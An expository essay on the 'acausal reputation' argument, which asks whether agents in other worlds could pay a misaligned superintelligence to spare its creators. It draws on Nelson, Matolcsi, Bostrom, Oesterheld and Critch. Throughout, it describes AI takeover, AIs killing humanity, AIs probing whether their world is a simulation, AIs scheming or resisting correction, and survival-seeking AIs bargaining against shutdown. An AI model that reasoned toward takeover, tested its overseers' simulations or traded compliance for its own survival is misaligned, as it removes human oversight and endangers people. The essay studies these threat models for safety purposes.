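# Acausal reputation: whether agents in other worlds could give a superintelligence reason to spare its creators

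## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Much of the writing about its dangers describes a superintelligence that already controls the world and is misaligned, meaning that its goals are not what its makers wanted. The stock example is the paperclipper, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Humans use land and energy that could go into paperclips, and once the paperclipper controls the world, no army, court or competitor remains to deter it from killing them.

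According to the acausal reputation argument, such an AI might still have a reason to leave humans alive. Agents in other worlds, which the AI can neither reach nor hear from, may be able to work out how it treats its makers. Some of those agents may care, and may spend resources on the AI's goals if it treats its makers well. An AI that values what happens in other worlds would then do better, by its own values, to follow a creator-sparing policy. Under such a policy, an AI that has taken over leaves its makers alive and free, giving up some progress toward its own goals.

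Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who proposed on the mailing list SL4 in 2007 that people deter a future rogue AI by promising to simulate it. That December, in the blog page *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson pointed to a forerunner, a 2004 paper in which the philosopher Adam Elga concluded that a villain facing a similar threat should be deterred. Nelson thought his own scheme had a small but not negligible chance of working. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the idea in a box in his book *Superintelligence*, calling it "anthropic capture". The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* summarises it as the idea that an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways the simulators would reward. That December, Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility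 Diversification*, considered a route through trade with AIs elsewhere. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in 2022 that decision theory will not save humanity from a misaligned AI, and Matolcsi published his reply on 29 September 2024.

Two versions of the argument recur throughout its history. In the simulation version, the agents who would reward the AI for sparing its creators run copies of its situation, so the AI may itself be a copy. In the prediction version, they only predict what the AI does. The prediction version is simpler and more closely resembles reputation.

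### Reputation without an audience

A roofer in a small town who does shoddy work loses customers. This requires a record of the roofer's work, people who consult it, and later jobs that they can give to someone else. If any of these is missing, the incentive disappears. A roofer on the last job before retirement has a record and plenty of observers, but no later jobs to lose.

Some proposals for controlling AI rely on the same mechanism. *Superintelligence 13* lists a social environment with punishments or social repercussions as one of Bostrom's "incentive methods", and such an environment often keeps present-day agents in line. It also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that people trust their neighbours because they share institutions that keep the peace, and that integrating AIs into such institutions matters more than giving them the right values. This may work for AIs that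 must go on dealing with humans, but it wouldn't restrain one that has taken over and, like the retiring roofer, no longer depends on future dealings.

The acausal argument replaces the record, the observers and the later dealings that ordinary reputation depends on. Partners take the place of observers. A partner is an agent in another world that spends resources on an AI's goals if that AI follows a policy of sparing its creators. It never sees what the AI did, so it relies on prediction instead of a record. It reasons about the AI's decision procedure, the process that turns what the AI wants and knows into action, and works out what that procedure does once the AI's creators are helpless. The partner's spending in worlds the AI cannot reach replaces later dealings. For example, a partner builds paperclips that a paperclip-making AI will never see, and the AI spares people whom the partner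 will never see. This is usually called acausal trade, an exchange between agents who cannot affect or signal each other, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other does.

The substitution changes what a reputation is based on. An ordinary reputation is based on past actions, so a patient cheat can behave well until the last day and then exploit the trust it has earned. An agent that rewards the AI based on good predictions takes the last day into account from the start. The AI also cannot repair a bad reputation by behaving well for a while, because the reputation belongs to its decision procedure, and every AI that runs the same procedure shares it.

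### Which other worlds, and how much they count

Writers on this subject use "other worlds" to mean at least four things, and the strength of the argument depends on which one they mean.

The most conservative reading of "other worlds" is distant regions of our own universe. If space extends far enough, it contains other civilizations and AIs, and because space is expanding, nothing sent from most of them will ever reach us. Bostrom counts the alien AIs in his paper by Hubble volume, a region roughly the size of what astronomers can observe from Earth. Agents offering rewards from such distances have presumably never heard of humans. Bostrom notes that they would have difficulty doing a favour directly for particular people on Earth, and that rewarding the local AI for doing it avoids this problem, because the local AI knows who lives there.

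Everett branches are the parallel histories that exist according to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. A branch that split from ours recently contains nearly the same people, and they may have solved alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Those people would know a lot about the AI's makers in our branch and have an obvious motive to help them. Matolcsi's scheme, in which humans who succeeded offer an AI resources to spare humans who failed, fits these branches most naturally.

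The boldest version of the argument includes all mathematically possible worlds. The cosmologist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure exists, and people discussing acausal trade often call this collection "Tegmark IV". The laws of physics vary across these worlds, so some agents rewarding the AI could have far more resources than anyone in our universe. Bostrom mentions that an AI might try to trade for influence in worlds whose physics allows far more paperclips than ours does. We have no observational evidence that any such world exists.

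Finally, merely counterfactual worlds are ways history could have gone but didn't, for instance if alignment research had started twenty years earlier. An AI that wants real paperclips cannot get any from agents in such a world. Those agents could matter only to an AI that judges its policy as if it did not yet know which world was real. Commenters under Matolcsi's essay disagreed about whether anyone should reason this way. One said they cared intrinsically only about the real world and saw no independent reason to act as though nonexistent worlds counted. Another replied that this position is puzzling, because someone who holds it would still sometimes want to bind their later self, even though that later self knows strictly more about which world is real.

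An AI that adds up paperclips across many existing worlds also needs to know how much weight to give each one, which is called the world's measure. Matolcsi explains in a footnote that people use measure because it is unclear whether simple counting is valid in an infinite universe. If space is infinite and every kind of civilization recurs in it, there are infinitely many paperclippers and infinitely many payers, so counting them cannot show which group is larger. One could instead compare how many of each there are per unit of volume. For Everett branches, quantum mechanics supplies a weight, the squared amplitude. A quantum event with two equally likely outcomes leaves each resulting branch with half the measure of the original, and after ten such events any particular sequence of outcomes has 1/1024 of it. There is no agreed way to weight the mathematically possible worlds, though a common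 suggestion is to favour those with short descriptions.

The argument weights paperclips by the measure of the worlds that contain them. If the worlds of the agents who would reward the AI for sparing its creators together have a tenth of the measure of the worlds where AIs like this one took over, then ten paperclips in the rewarding agents' worlds are worth one in the AI's own.

### Newcomb's problem

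Even if an AI cares about paperclips in other worlds, nothing it does to its makers can cause an agent there to reward it. Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment named after the physicist William Newcomb, isolates this difficulty.

A player faces two boxes. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor has already studied the player, and it put the million in the closed box only if it expected the player to take only that box.

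Causal decision theory (CDT), on which an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects, favours taking both boxes. The million is already in the closed box or it is not, and in either case taking both brings $1,000 more. But with a good predictor, most players who take only the closed box leave with a million, and most who take both leave with a thousand. Evidential decision theory (EDT), on which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand, favours taking only the closed box. So do updateless and functional decision theory (UDT and FDT), on which an agent should choose what its decision procedure outputs wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

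The predictor need not be good for this second line to work. Let *p* be the probability that it predicts correctly, the same for both kinds of player, and let every dollar be worth as much as the last. The expected winnings are then:

- closed box alone: *p* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking only the closed box is better when 2*p* × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,001,000, which means when *p* is above 0.5005, so the predictor only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

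Newcomb's predictor needs to be right only just over 50.05% of the time to justify taking one box, because the million is a thousand times the thousand given up. The choice depends on the probability of finding the million after taking one box minus the probability of finding it after taking both. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, this difference is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. At 50.05% it is 0.001, the ratio of the thousand to the million. In the argument about AI, the corresponding quantity is sensitivity, which is the probability of being paid if the AI spares its creators minus the probability of being paid if it does not. In general, the sacrifice is worth making when sensitivity times payment is greater than cost.

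A predictor can be accurate without being sensitive to what each player does. Suppose 90% of players take one box, and a predictor fills every closed box without examining any player. It is right 90% of the time, but its sensitivity is zero, so every player who knows this should take both boxes. Likewise, an agent that guesses that most AIs spare their makers, and rewards every AI on that basis, gives no AI a reason to spare its makers.

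### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

Newcomb's predictor has no stake in the outcome, whereas an agent offering a reward gives something up and wants something in return. Because both sides make choices, the situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each player then earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

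If the other player is an exact copy, running the same program on the same inputs, the two choices cannot differ, so either both players get 3 or both get 1. CDT still recommends defection because neither choice causes the other. EDT, UDT and FDT recommend cooperation.

A near-copy makes the same choice only with some probability *q*. Cooperating then earns 3*q* on average, and defecting earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*). Cooperating earns more when *q* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. This threshold is far higher than in Newcomb's problem because the temptation to defect is large compared with the gain from cooperation. Advocates of acausal reputation have in mind small concessions in return for large rewards, which would lower the threshold.

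However, a paperclipper and a civilization that wants humans spared are nothing like near-copies, so neither can assume that the other will do whatever it does. They have to rely on conditional policies instead. The civilization rewards the AI only if it predicts that the AI spares its makers, and the AI spares them only if it predicts that a civilization will reward it on that condition. Two agents with these policies can reach a deal, but it is equally consistent for each to predict that the other will refuse, and therefore to refuse.

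The conditions matter because an agent that wants only paperclips doesn't value cooperation for its own sake. If the other player cooperates no matter what, the agent will defect and take the 5 points. Humans who have lost control of their world are in roughly the same position as that player, because what they do no longer depends on what the AI will choose. Any reason for the AI to spare them must therefore come from third parties.

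### Five conditions

For the argument to go through, all of the following have to hold.

1. Someone in other worlds wants the creators spared, and wants it enough to pay.
2. The payment exceeds the cost of sparing them.
3. The AI's decision theory and its values respond to the payment.
4. The payment depends on what the AI really does.
5. No rival offer or threat outweighs it.

Bostrom hopes that some alien AIs might be willing to trade for humans' benefit, because they respect the biological civilizations that produce superintelligences or give weight to the interests of particular existing people. He also tries to show that a little goodwill could benefit humans greatly. His example is an AI deliberately built to be easy to trade with, because it wants other AIs to make some object that takes few resources, such as a particular small data file. This AI controls 100 billion galaxies, and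 he calculates that it would give up a billion of them to have 1% more of the alien AIs make the file. He then supposes that those aliens capture 1% of the gain from trade, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values get 1% of the weight within that group. Humans would still get a thousand galaxies. His formula for the AI's goals actually implies a sacrifice of only 100 million galaxies, which would leave humans with a hundred, but this barely weakens his point. The bigger weaknesses are that he simply assumes the last three 1% figures, and that an ordinary paperclipper has no built-in wish for anything that aliens can make with so few resources.

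Whether an AI gains by sparing its creators depends on measure and sensitivity, as well as on what it gives up and what agents in other worlds offer in return. Suppose the AI gives up one planet, the other agents' worlds have a tenth of the measure of the AI's, and the sensitivity is one half. Those agents must then offer more than twenty planets' worth of paperclips for the AI to gain overall. Rewarding the AI makes sense for them only if a policy of rewarding makes sparing more likely.

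The argument can fail because of either an AI's decision theory or its values. An AI might accept all the reasoning about Newcomb's problem and still care only about paperclips that it has itself causally produced, which is one reason Bostrom gives why a paperclipper may not find acausal trade profitable. Nelson's list of things that could go wrong, also on the page headed *Adam Elga on deterrence*, includes an AI with an explicit goal of never letting anyone manipulate it by rewards or punishments. The list also includes the possibility that the AI destroys the world before it thinks about any of this. Nelson had the simulation version in mind, but both problems apply to other versions too.

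The reward must depend on what the AI actually does, which means the reward's sensitivity to the AI's behavior must be above zero. The agents offering the reward must therefore predict well enough to distinguish an AI that spares its creators from one that looks the same to them but kills its creators.

The two-player examples leave out the difficulty of rival agents. Matolcsi concedes that there may be too many possible simulators with too many different goals, so the AI might disregard them all or follow the most likely ones, whether or not they are friendly to humans. The same problem arises with agents that would reward the AI based on predictions of its behavior, without simulating it. An AI that will spare humans in exchange for something will also consider what others offer for the same land and energy. Some agents may prefer to threaten the AI, committing to make it worse off unless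 it complies, even though carrying out the threat would leave them worse off too.

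## Payment from worlds where alignment succeeded

In the most concrete version of the argument, the payers (agents who reward an AI for sparing its makers) are civilizations much like ours. They built an aligned superintelligence, became enormously rich, and set aside a little of their wealth for misaligned AIs in other worlds.

### Nelson's promise

In his 2007 message to SL4, Rolf Nelson asked readers to imagine that only two futures were possible. In one, somebody invents an AI that is friendly to humans in 2040. In the other, somebody accidentally releases a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI has read the whole internet and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone as a side effect. Nelson supposed that nobody could change the odds between these futures, and asked what a person in 2007 could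 still do about the bad one.

He proposed making a public promise about what to do if the friendly AI arrives. In about 2050, the person who made the promise will ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. They will run the copy until it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy mankind. If it goes ahead, they will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it rewrites itself to be friendly and finds a harmless way to do the calculation, they will let it finish. The rogue AI of 2040 will have read this promise and won't know whether it is the original or the copy, so it may spare mankind.

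Nelson also suggested a more general promise, since both AIs would be far better than he was at designing such deals. The person promises to ask the friendly AI which promise, made in 2007, would have worked best, and then to act as though they had made it. He saw some danger that the friendly AI would secretly refuse to cooperate. *Things that could go wrong* (2007), a blog page from that December, presents this kind of deterrence as a possible last line of defence. One of the failures it lists is an AI whose reasoning departs from ideal Bayesian logic, the standard rules for updating probabilities on evidence.

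The calculation was a convenient choice of goal because its answer is the same inside a simulation as outside. A paperclipper might not count simulated paperclips as paperclips, in which case nothing it could gain inside the simulation would interest it. Nelson's promise also sets a demanding condition, since the rogue AI has to become friendly. In Matolcsi's version, the reward is real planets, and the AI has to give up only one.

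### Matolcsi's terms

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* starts from a future in which humanity has built an aligned superintelligence and settled a large part of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that this civilization run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations only have to convince an AI that can just barely take over its world and hasn't yet built anything much smarter than itself. If computer simulations aren't good enough, he would use real planets under a false sky, where life evolves and eventually builds an AI.

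When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To earn the payment, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. Then it must rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It may intervene only as much as needed to stop humanity from wiping itself out with new technology.

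The AI has to make this change before it becomes much smarter or better informed, and without first testing whether its world is real. Building a very capable successor to look for flaws in the simulation would count as a test. So would large-scale space colonization, because the simulators would have to model a much bigger world. The AI has to make the change early because, as it spreads across the universe, it will increasingly doubt that anyone would simulate so much space for its sake. If it were still free to change its mind, it might then decide that it was in the real world and use the Earth for something else.

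Making the change permanent is difficult because the AI has to guarantee the behaviour of every later version of itself, which is roughly the alignment problem again. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs. He thinks this is a small burden, because the AI would be wise to solve the problem anyway before building smarter successors.

If the AI complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe, with some restrictions, such as a ban on torturing sentient beings. Matolcsi also says what he would personally give in return for other conduct.

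| What the AI does | What it gets |
|---|---|
| Leaves humans alone and binds itself to go on doing so | 10 planets |
| Also improves Earth in ways that he would later approve of and the inhabitants don't really object to | 10 more planets |
| Kills some people while taking over | Less than 10 planets, in proportion to the deaths, but still 2 if it permanently leaves some humans alive and free |
| Kills everyone physically but runs digital copies of their minds | 2 planets, if the copies have experiences like those of the originals |
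| Starts harming humans for no good reason, or tests whether its world is real before binding itself | At best, a server to run on |

The server is for an AI that refuses the deal. Matolcsi wants every AI he creates to be better off for having been created, partly for moral reasons and partly so that his offer doesn't count as a threat.

He admits that he made up the figure of 10, and he would raise the payment or run more simulations if necessary, but it illustrates how a paperclipper would decide. Let *s* be the probability that the paperclipper is in one of these simulations. By complying, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it isn't, so complying is worthwhile when 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, or when *s* is above 1/11 (about 9%). If the payment were two planets, *s* would have to be above 1/3.

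The deductions for killing are a much weaker incentive. An AI that kills a tenth of humanity on its way to power loses one planet out of ten. If it is racing rivals for control of a universe, it will accept that loss for even a tiny improvement in its chances. Matolcsi concedes that his offer wouldn't stop the AI from launching a nuclear attack on the United States if that brought it closer to world domination. So the scheme protects, at most, the people who are still alive once the AI has secured its position.

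Matolcsi hopes for a better bargain with an AI that only wants to survive, or that has a limited goal like the one in Nelson's example. Such an AI has little use for an extra planet but badly wants to avoid being shut down. If it built a successor aligned with humans and handed over power, he would guarantee its survival or the completion of its task. If it merely left humans alone, he would give it a 50% chance, and if it harmed them needlessly, at most 25%. He would reward an AI that could have schemed but let its makers correct its goals at least as much as one that took over and then handed back power, because otherwise the offer might encourage takeovers. Commenters pointed out that other simulators could make competing offers to the same AI, and Matolcsi agreed that this more ambitious bargain was less likely to work than he had thought.

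### The same deal without simulations

In the prediction version, a safe civilization studies which misaligned AIs arise in worlds like its own, predicts how each would treat its makers, and spends resources on the goals of the AIs that would spare them. None of these AIs has to run in the civilization's own world.

A paperclipper can accept this deal even if it is certain nobody is simulating it. Suppose the worlds where alignment succeeded have the same total measure as the worlds where this paperclipper took over, and the agents offering the deal predict perfectly. The paperclipper then gives up one planet and gets ten. In a discussion under Matolcsi's essay, Soares argued that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that cares about the whole of reality. To such an AI, a million simulations that each earn it ten planets are worth the same as one prediction that earns it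 ten million.

Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that maximises its expected paperclips, but he would still run the simulations. He thinks the first AI to take over may reason less well than that, and might dismiss acausal trade but still worry that it is in a simulation. He also suspects that predicting such a complex mind may require running something like a simulation of it. But one commenter noted that predicting the AI without running it would avoid the moral problem of creating sentient AIs to test them.

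The requirement that the AI bind itself still has a purpose here. Payers who predicted only the AI's first decision would also reward an AI that spared its makers for a century and then changed its mind. They have to predict a billion years of behaviour, which is easier if the AI binds itself at the start.

In either version, the AI has to guess what the payers want. Soares doubts that humans could specify this well enough for an AI to deliver it. Matolcsi replies that the AI faced the same kind of problem in training, when it learned to predict which actions humans would reward. He also asks only that the AI leave people alone and prevent other catastrophes, not that it build an ideal future.

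### Why both sides can gain

Suppose humans control every planet in one world and a paperclipper controls every planet in another world of equal measure. Under the deal, humans in the first world give up ten planets and the paperclipper in the second gives up Earth. Across both worlds, the paperclipper gains nine planets and humans lose nine.

The deal can therefore benefit humans only if they care about something other than the number of planets they have, and many people do. A civilization with billions of planets would hardly notice the loss of ten, and a lot of people would gladly give up ten distant planets to save everyone on Earth from being killed. A paperclipper values all planets alike and doesn't care whether people live on the one it gives up.

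A total utilitarian, who judges an outcome by the sum of everyone's well-being, would refuse the deal because ten planets can support far more happy lives than one. Matolcsi acknowledges this and says he has become more sympathetic to total utilitarianism. But he also gives a lot of weight to common-sense morality, including the wish that his friends and their children not be killed.

Soares guessed that one big universe full of people would be more than twice as good as two small ones, since two people in the same room can have more fun than two people in separate rooms. If so, even an equal swap would be a loss. Matolcsi answers that people who want to save Earth elsewhere can give up part of their own share without anyone else's agreement. He calculates that if everyone alive today got an equal part of the universe, 80 people could together give up a hundred-millionth of it. He also objects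 to people who warn that AI will kill everyone's children but wouldn't commit a billionth of humanity's future resources to making that less likely.

One commenter asked which consistent set of values would favour the deal. If the payers want human society to continue somewhere, it already continues in their own world. If they want as many Earths as possible, they can turn the ten planets into ten new Earths at home instead of saving one elsewhere. Matolcsi said the commenter was probably right. He still thought the deal was obviously good, because his common-sense intuitions about Earth's survival were strong enough to justify giving up such a tiny share of the universe. He also suspected that every moral theory would turn out somewhat incoherent.

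A simpler defence of the payers is that they may care about the particular people in the other world and regard them as irreplaceable. Parents whose child is in danger wouldn't accept ten other children instead, or even a perfect copy. But another commenter pointed out that payers who do regard a copy as a full replacement could use fewer resources by asking the AI only to kill everyone instantly and painlessly, then recreating the same people themselves.

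### AIs with unknown or unacceptable goals

The payers won't know in advance what a particular misaligned AI wants. Soares pointed out that if humanity survives in 1% of branches, the other 99% may be divided among AIs with many different goals, with perhaps 1% making paperclips, another 1% making giant gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors would have trouble working out what killed the people in the other branches, and they would have many different AIs to pay.

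Matolcsi replies that the payers can sample AI goals in proportion to how often they arise. Suppose there are 100 equally common goals, and each successful civilization picks one at random and spends its whole payment on it. An AI that wants gold obelisks then gives up one planet in 1% of the worlds where alignment failed and gets ten planets in 1% of the worlds where it succeeded. If the two groups of worlds have equal measure, the AI gains as much from the deal as it would if every AI wanted obelisks.

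This works for any number of goals, provided that there are enough worlds. One commenter supposed that describing an AI's goals takes 100 bits. That allows 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible AIs, and no civilization could give ten planets to each. Matolcsi answered that each civilization can spin a "big quantum wheel" and give planets only to the AI that comes up, so that different AIs get planets in different branches. This doesn't help if there is only one world, in which case he would fall back on the simulation version, where the AI only has to believe that it is more likely than not in a simulation run by humans.

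The sample also has to resemble the AIs that really exist. Soares initially thought it wouldn't. He compared the problem to a box of gas that was long ago compressed into one corner. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the molecules today, but very hard to find one that really traces back to that corner. Similarly, payers might spend nearly everything on plausible AIs that never existed. Matolcsi later persuaded him in a private exchange that he was wrong. Payers could sample the misaligned AIs that young civilizations in their own part of the universe are about to launch. Even a rough sample would be good enough if no AI could predict that the sample favoured goals unlike its own. Soares still thought the scheme amounted to local aliens buying humans from the AI.

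A generous payment also leaves room for error. Suppose the payers offer ten planets for each one the AI gives up, and their worlds and the AI's have equal measure. The AI would still gain if the payers picked its goal a fifth as often as they should, and it would break even at a tenth.

Some goals are too repugnant for the payers to support. Matolcsi thinks this is fairly likely to be a problem, because an AI trained on human data may have strong preferences about what happens to humans or other sentient beings. He wouldn't mind an AI that wanted to fill space with rats on heroin, but he thinks giving ten planets to some AIs would be a moral atrocity. Others might want something from people in their own world that the payers couldn't allow.

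Matolcsi proposes promising such an AI a substitute that it values just as much. If it loves hunting foxes, for example, the payers could give it 30 planets with non-sentient robot foxes instead of 10 with real ones. Even a total utilitarian might give up a lot to get an AI to make a binding promise not to fill the universe with something horrible. Matolcsi accepts that no compromise may be possible with some AIs, which might then destroy the Earth.

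### Whether anyone would pay once safe

By the time a civilization can pay, its own people are safe. It faces the paperclipper's choice in reverse, and if it reasons by CDT, it will keep its planets. It may still pay because it thinks the deal is right or because it promised to. Matolcsi originally wanted to rely on a promise. He feared that after a million years of safety, his future self would no longer feel any urgency and would decide that ten planets were too much to pay for one.

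Two commenters objected to this plan. One thought people should promise only to consider the scheme carefully later, because acausal trade could be dangerous and strong commitments now would be unwise. The other said that nothing people do today could bind their later selves. A child might vow to spend all their future money on comic books, but the adult would ignore the vow. The commenter argued that Matolcsi's later self will likewise pay only if he already thinks paying is a good idea.

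Matolcsi agreed that he couldn't bind himself, but he thought the size of the promise mattered. He expected that a child who solemnly vows to spend a hundred-millionth of their money on action figures would usually do it as an adult. For someone with a billion dollars, that would be ten dollars. The critic replied that money matters less to people as they get richer because they run out of good uses for it. Future utilitarians who could turn resources directly into what they value wouldn't run out, so they would miss even a tiny fraction much more.

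This reply is strongest if everyone in the future is a utilitarian of that kind. Anyone who isn't, and who controls some resources, could still pay. Matolcsi thinks that a good future would include such people, and that some of the humans who lived through the danger may still be alive to remember it. Another commenter, who agreed with most of the essay, thought that an early promise was important only under narrow assumptions, since people who care as much about other worlds as about their own can pay when the time comes.

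A misaligned AI has to decide without knowing whether the payers will follow through. One commenter suggested that it would put the chance of payment at one half and still accept. Half of ten planets is more than one, but the commenter gave no reason for choosing one half. An AI that understands people well might expect them to lose interest once they are safe. In the ten-for-one example, where the two groups of worlds have equal measure, it should refuse if it thinks the chance of payment is below one in ten.

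Even a civilization that intends to pay may divide its resources among too many AIs. *Believable Promises* considers a group that promises a rogue AI a certain amount of resources for making paperclips, and may later want to bargain with other rogue AIs. The first AI has to consider how much of its share will remain after those negotiations. Payers who choose AIs by sampling can avoid this problem by fixing each AI's payment in advance and never renegotiating it, but they would have to keep to that rule for as long as new AIs turned up.

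Matolcsi eventually made a weaker promise. If humanity succeeds and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know the outcome, argue for something like his scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his own resources on it. The promise holds only if nobody has found a serious new objection and the scheme would still use only a small fraction of the universe. He added that he would now describe the plan as a form of insurance between young civilizations that don't yet know whether they will succeed.

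A promise like this isn't enforceable, but it gives an AI some evidence about what people in worlds where alignment succeeded will want. Matolcsi said he wrote the essay mainly to provide such evidence. He invited others who fear AI and aren't strict utilitarians to leave similar promises in the comments, where a future AI might read them.

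## Reputation for sparing the weak, judged by strangers

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the agents who reward the AI want humans to survive. Most agents in a large universe have never heard of humans, and many wouldn't care about them if they had. They might still reward an AI for sparing its makers, because they want strong agents in general to spare weak ones. This version of the argument is the closest to ordinary reputation, where someone can refuse to hire a roofer known for cheating widows without knowing any of the widows.

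An agent of this kind acts as a judge, predicting how an AI treats whoever is at its mercy and rewarding the AI for leaving them alone. The judge doesn't need a description of humans or their wishes, and there may be far more such agents than civilizations like ours. But it is hard to explain why any of these agents would reward the AI.

### The oldest superintelligence

Scott Alexander gave an early answer in a short story, *The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (2017), written about five years before he reposted it on his blog, Slate Star Codex. In the story, an alien species builds a superintelligence called 9-tsiak more than two billion years ago. Within milliseconds, 9-tsiak concludes that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence in the universe, and that any older one will be strong enough to destroy it. It therefore builds a model of the oldest superintelligence and tries to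 negotiate its surrender, threatening to ruin as much of space as it can if it gets no terms.

The modelled Older Brother replies that he is frightened too. He is the oldest by definition, but he couldn't know this when he woke, and he also spent his first milliseconds negotiating a surrender. So every superintelligence, including the oldest, has a reason to accept a bargain in which the stronger side protects the weaker. In his example, two star systems are a thousand light years apart, and an AI that wakes in one can't tell whether the other has already produced a rival. Under the bargain, each AI trades an even chance of annihilation for near-certain survival. The two may merge their goals, or the stronger may leave the weaker its own star system.

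A biological civilization built Older Brother, so he also wants older AIs to leave such civilizations untouched. He commits to destroying any AI that would not have spared his makers had he never existed, which goes beyond withholding a reward to punishment. 9-tsiak agrees to spare every species that might build a superintelligence and to hide its own engineering from them. In the story, this is why humans see no aliens.

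Here, a stronger AI judges whether a newcomer would compromise with weaker AIs and spare the species that might build more of them. The stronger AI's motive comes from its first moments, when it didn't know who else existed.

Commenters on Slate Star Codex found the last request hard to justify. One pointed out that an AI that is never built can't retaliate, and that any AI thinking about the problem already exists. Such an AI could make peace with the AIs it meets and conquer every species that hasn't built one yet. Another noted that meddling with a species also causes some AI to be created, which would owe its existence to the meddling. Only hypothetical AIs would have a grievance, and the commenter saw no reason to worry about them.

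A third objection was that an AI that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of filling the whole universe to being certain to fill half. This counts against dividing the universe evenly, but much less against sparing one planet. Such an AI accepts any deal that raises the number of paperclips it expects.

The story's bargain also fails to cover humans. It protects species because they may one day build a superintelligence, but by the time a paperclipper has taken over, humans have already built theirs, and the paperclipper will make sure they never build a rival.

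### Helping those who cannot repay

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues for a kind of cooperation that doesn't depend on punishment. It builds on what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the reasoning by which near-copies cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In the opening example, 20 people who reason alike must each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without consulting the others. Cooperating adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and defecting adds $5 to one's own. Each person gets $5 if all 20 defect and $38 if all 20 cooperate.

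The people who benefit from an agent's cooperation don't have to be the ones who can repay it. Oesterheld shows this with a "donation ladder", a long list of participants who each choose between giving $5 to the next person down and keeping $2. Nobody can do anything for the person above. But a participant who doesn't know their position should still give, because the person above faces the same choice and will probably make it the same way. Let *d* be the amount by which a participant's decision to give raises the probability that the person above gives. Ignoring the small chance of being at the top, giving is worthwhile when 5*d* is greater than 2, which means *d* must be above 0.4. Here *d* plays the same role as sensitivity in Newcomb's problem.

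Oesterheld applies the reasoning to a civilization that comes across a much more primitive one. The primitive civilization still suffers from diseases that the stronger one could cure instantly, and its defences are very weak. Advisers to the stronger civilization's leader recommend destroying the primitive one and taking its resources. But most civilizations in this example hide, so nobody knows which is the most powerful. If the leader spares the weaker civilization, this is evidence that even stronger civilizations, reasoning in the same way, will spare the leader's own.

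In this account, an AI's choice is evidence about the choices of similar agents elsewhere. The AI helps others because agents like it are then more likely to help its own goals. The agents don't actually judge each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, now calls the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. Its *Overview* lists work on the idea up to 2025 but states that it is not a current research priority there.

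Oesterheld thinks cooperators can safely exclude agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all, since every agent who cooperates knows that this exclusion will never affect it. Few humans reason this way, so a paperclipper could exclude most of them without giving other superrational agents any reason to exclude it. He also recommends that each cooperator pursue a weighted sum of all the cooperators' goals. A paperclipper that did so would keep humans alive only if enough of the other cooperators wanted it to.

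### Norms among civilizations that never meet

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2023 that people pay too much attention to trades between two distant agents. He thinks civilizations would do better to work out what distant agents in general want, and that they would also settle on shared norms. Each civilization would have some influence over the norms and could refuse certain kinds of trade. They would arrive at these norms by reasoning about one another, which Critch considers more efficient than running simulations.

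In Critch's account, the judges are all the civilizations that think about what the norms should be. He expects many of the norms to be about respecting boundaries, such as a person's skin, a family's fence or a country's border. Crossing a boundary requires the consent of whoever is on the other side, so aliens should get humanity's consent before visiting Earth. An AI that killed its makers would clearly violate such a norm. The judges want to go on existing, so they won't agree to rules against their own existence. But he strongly suspects that the norms are not compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically, and he doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

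Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, calls the judges the "cosmic host", meaning whoever's preferences dominate at the largest scale, whether they are advanced civilizations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. The host may care about regions it can't control, out of benevolence or for other reasons. For example, one member may want a distant agent to behave in a certain way because a second member predicts that agent's behaviour and acts on the prediction. The host can influence distant agents through conditional policies, as in acausal trade. Bostrom concludes that humans should try to build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", meaning one that is cooperative, modest and respectful of the host's norms.

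Bostrom states no norm about sparing creators or weaker agents, and some of his reasoning counts against one. He suggests that the host may want humans to build a superintelligence because it would be better than humans at learning and following the host's norms. A host with this wish needn't care what happens to the builders afterwards. Under those norms, the preferences of more powerful agents might also count for more. Bostrom also considers a host made up mostly of AIs from failed attempts at alignment. If such failures generally produced AIs with the same goal, he thinks the host might well prefer that humans fail too.

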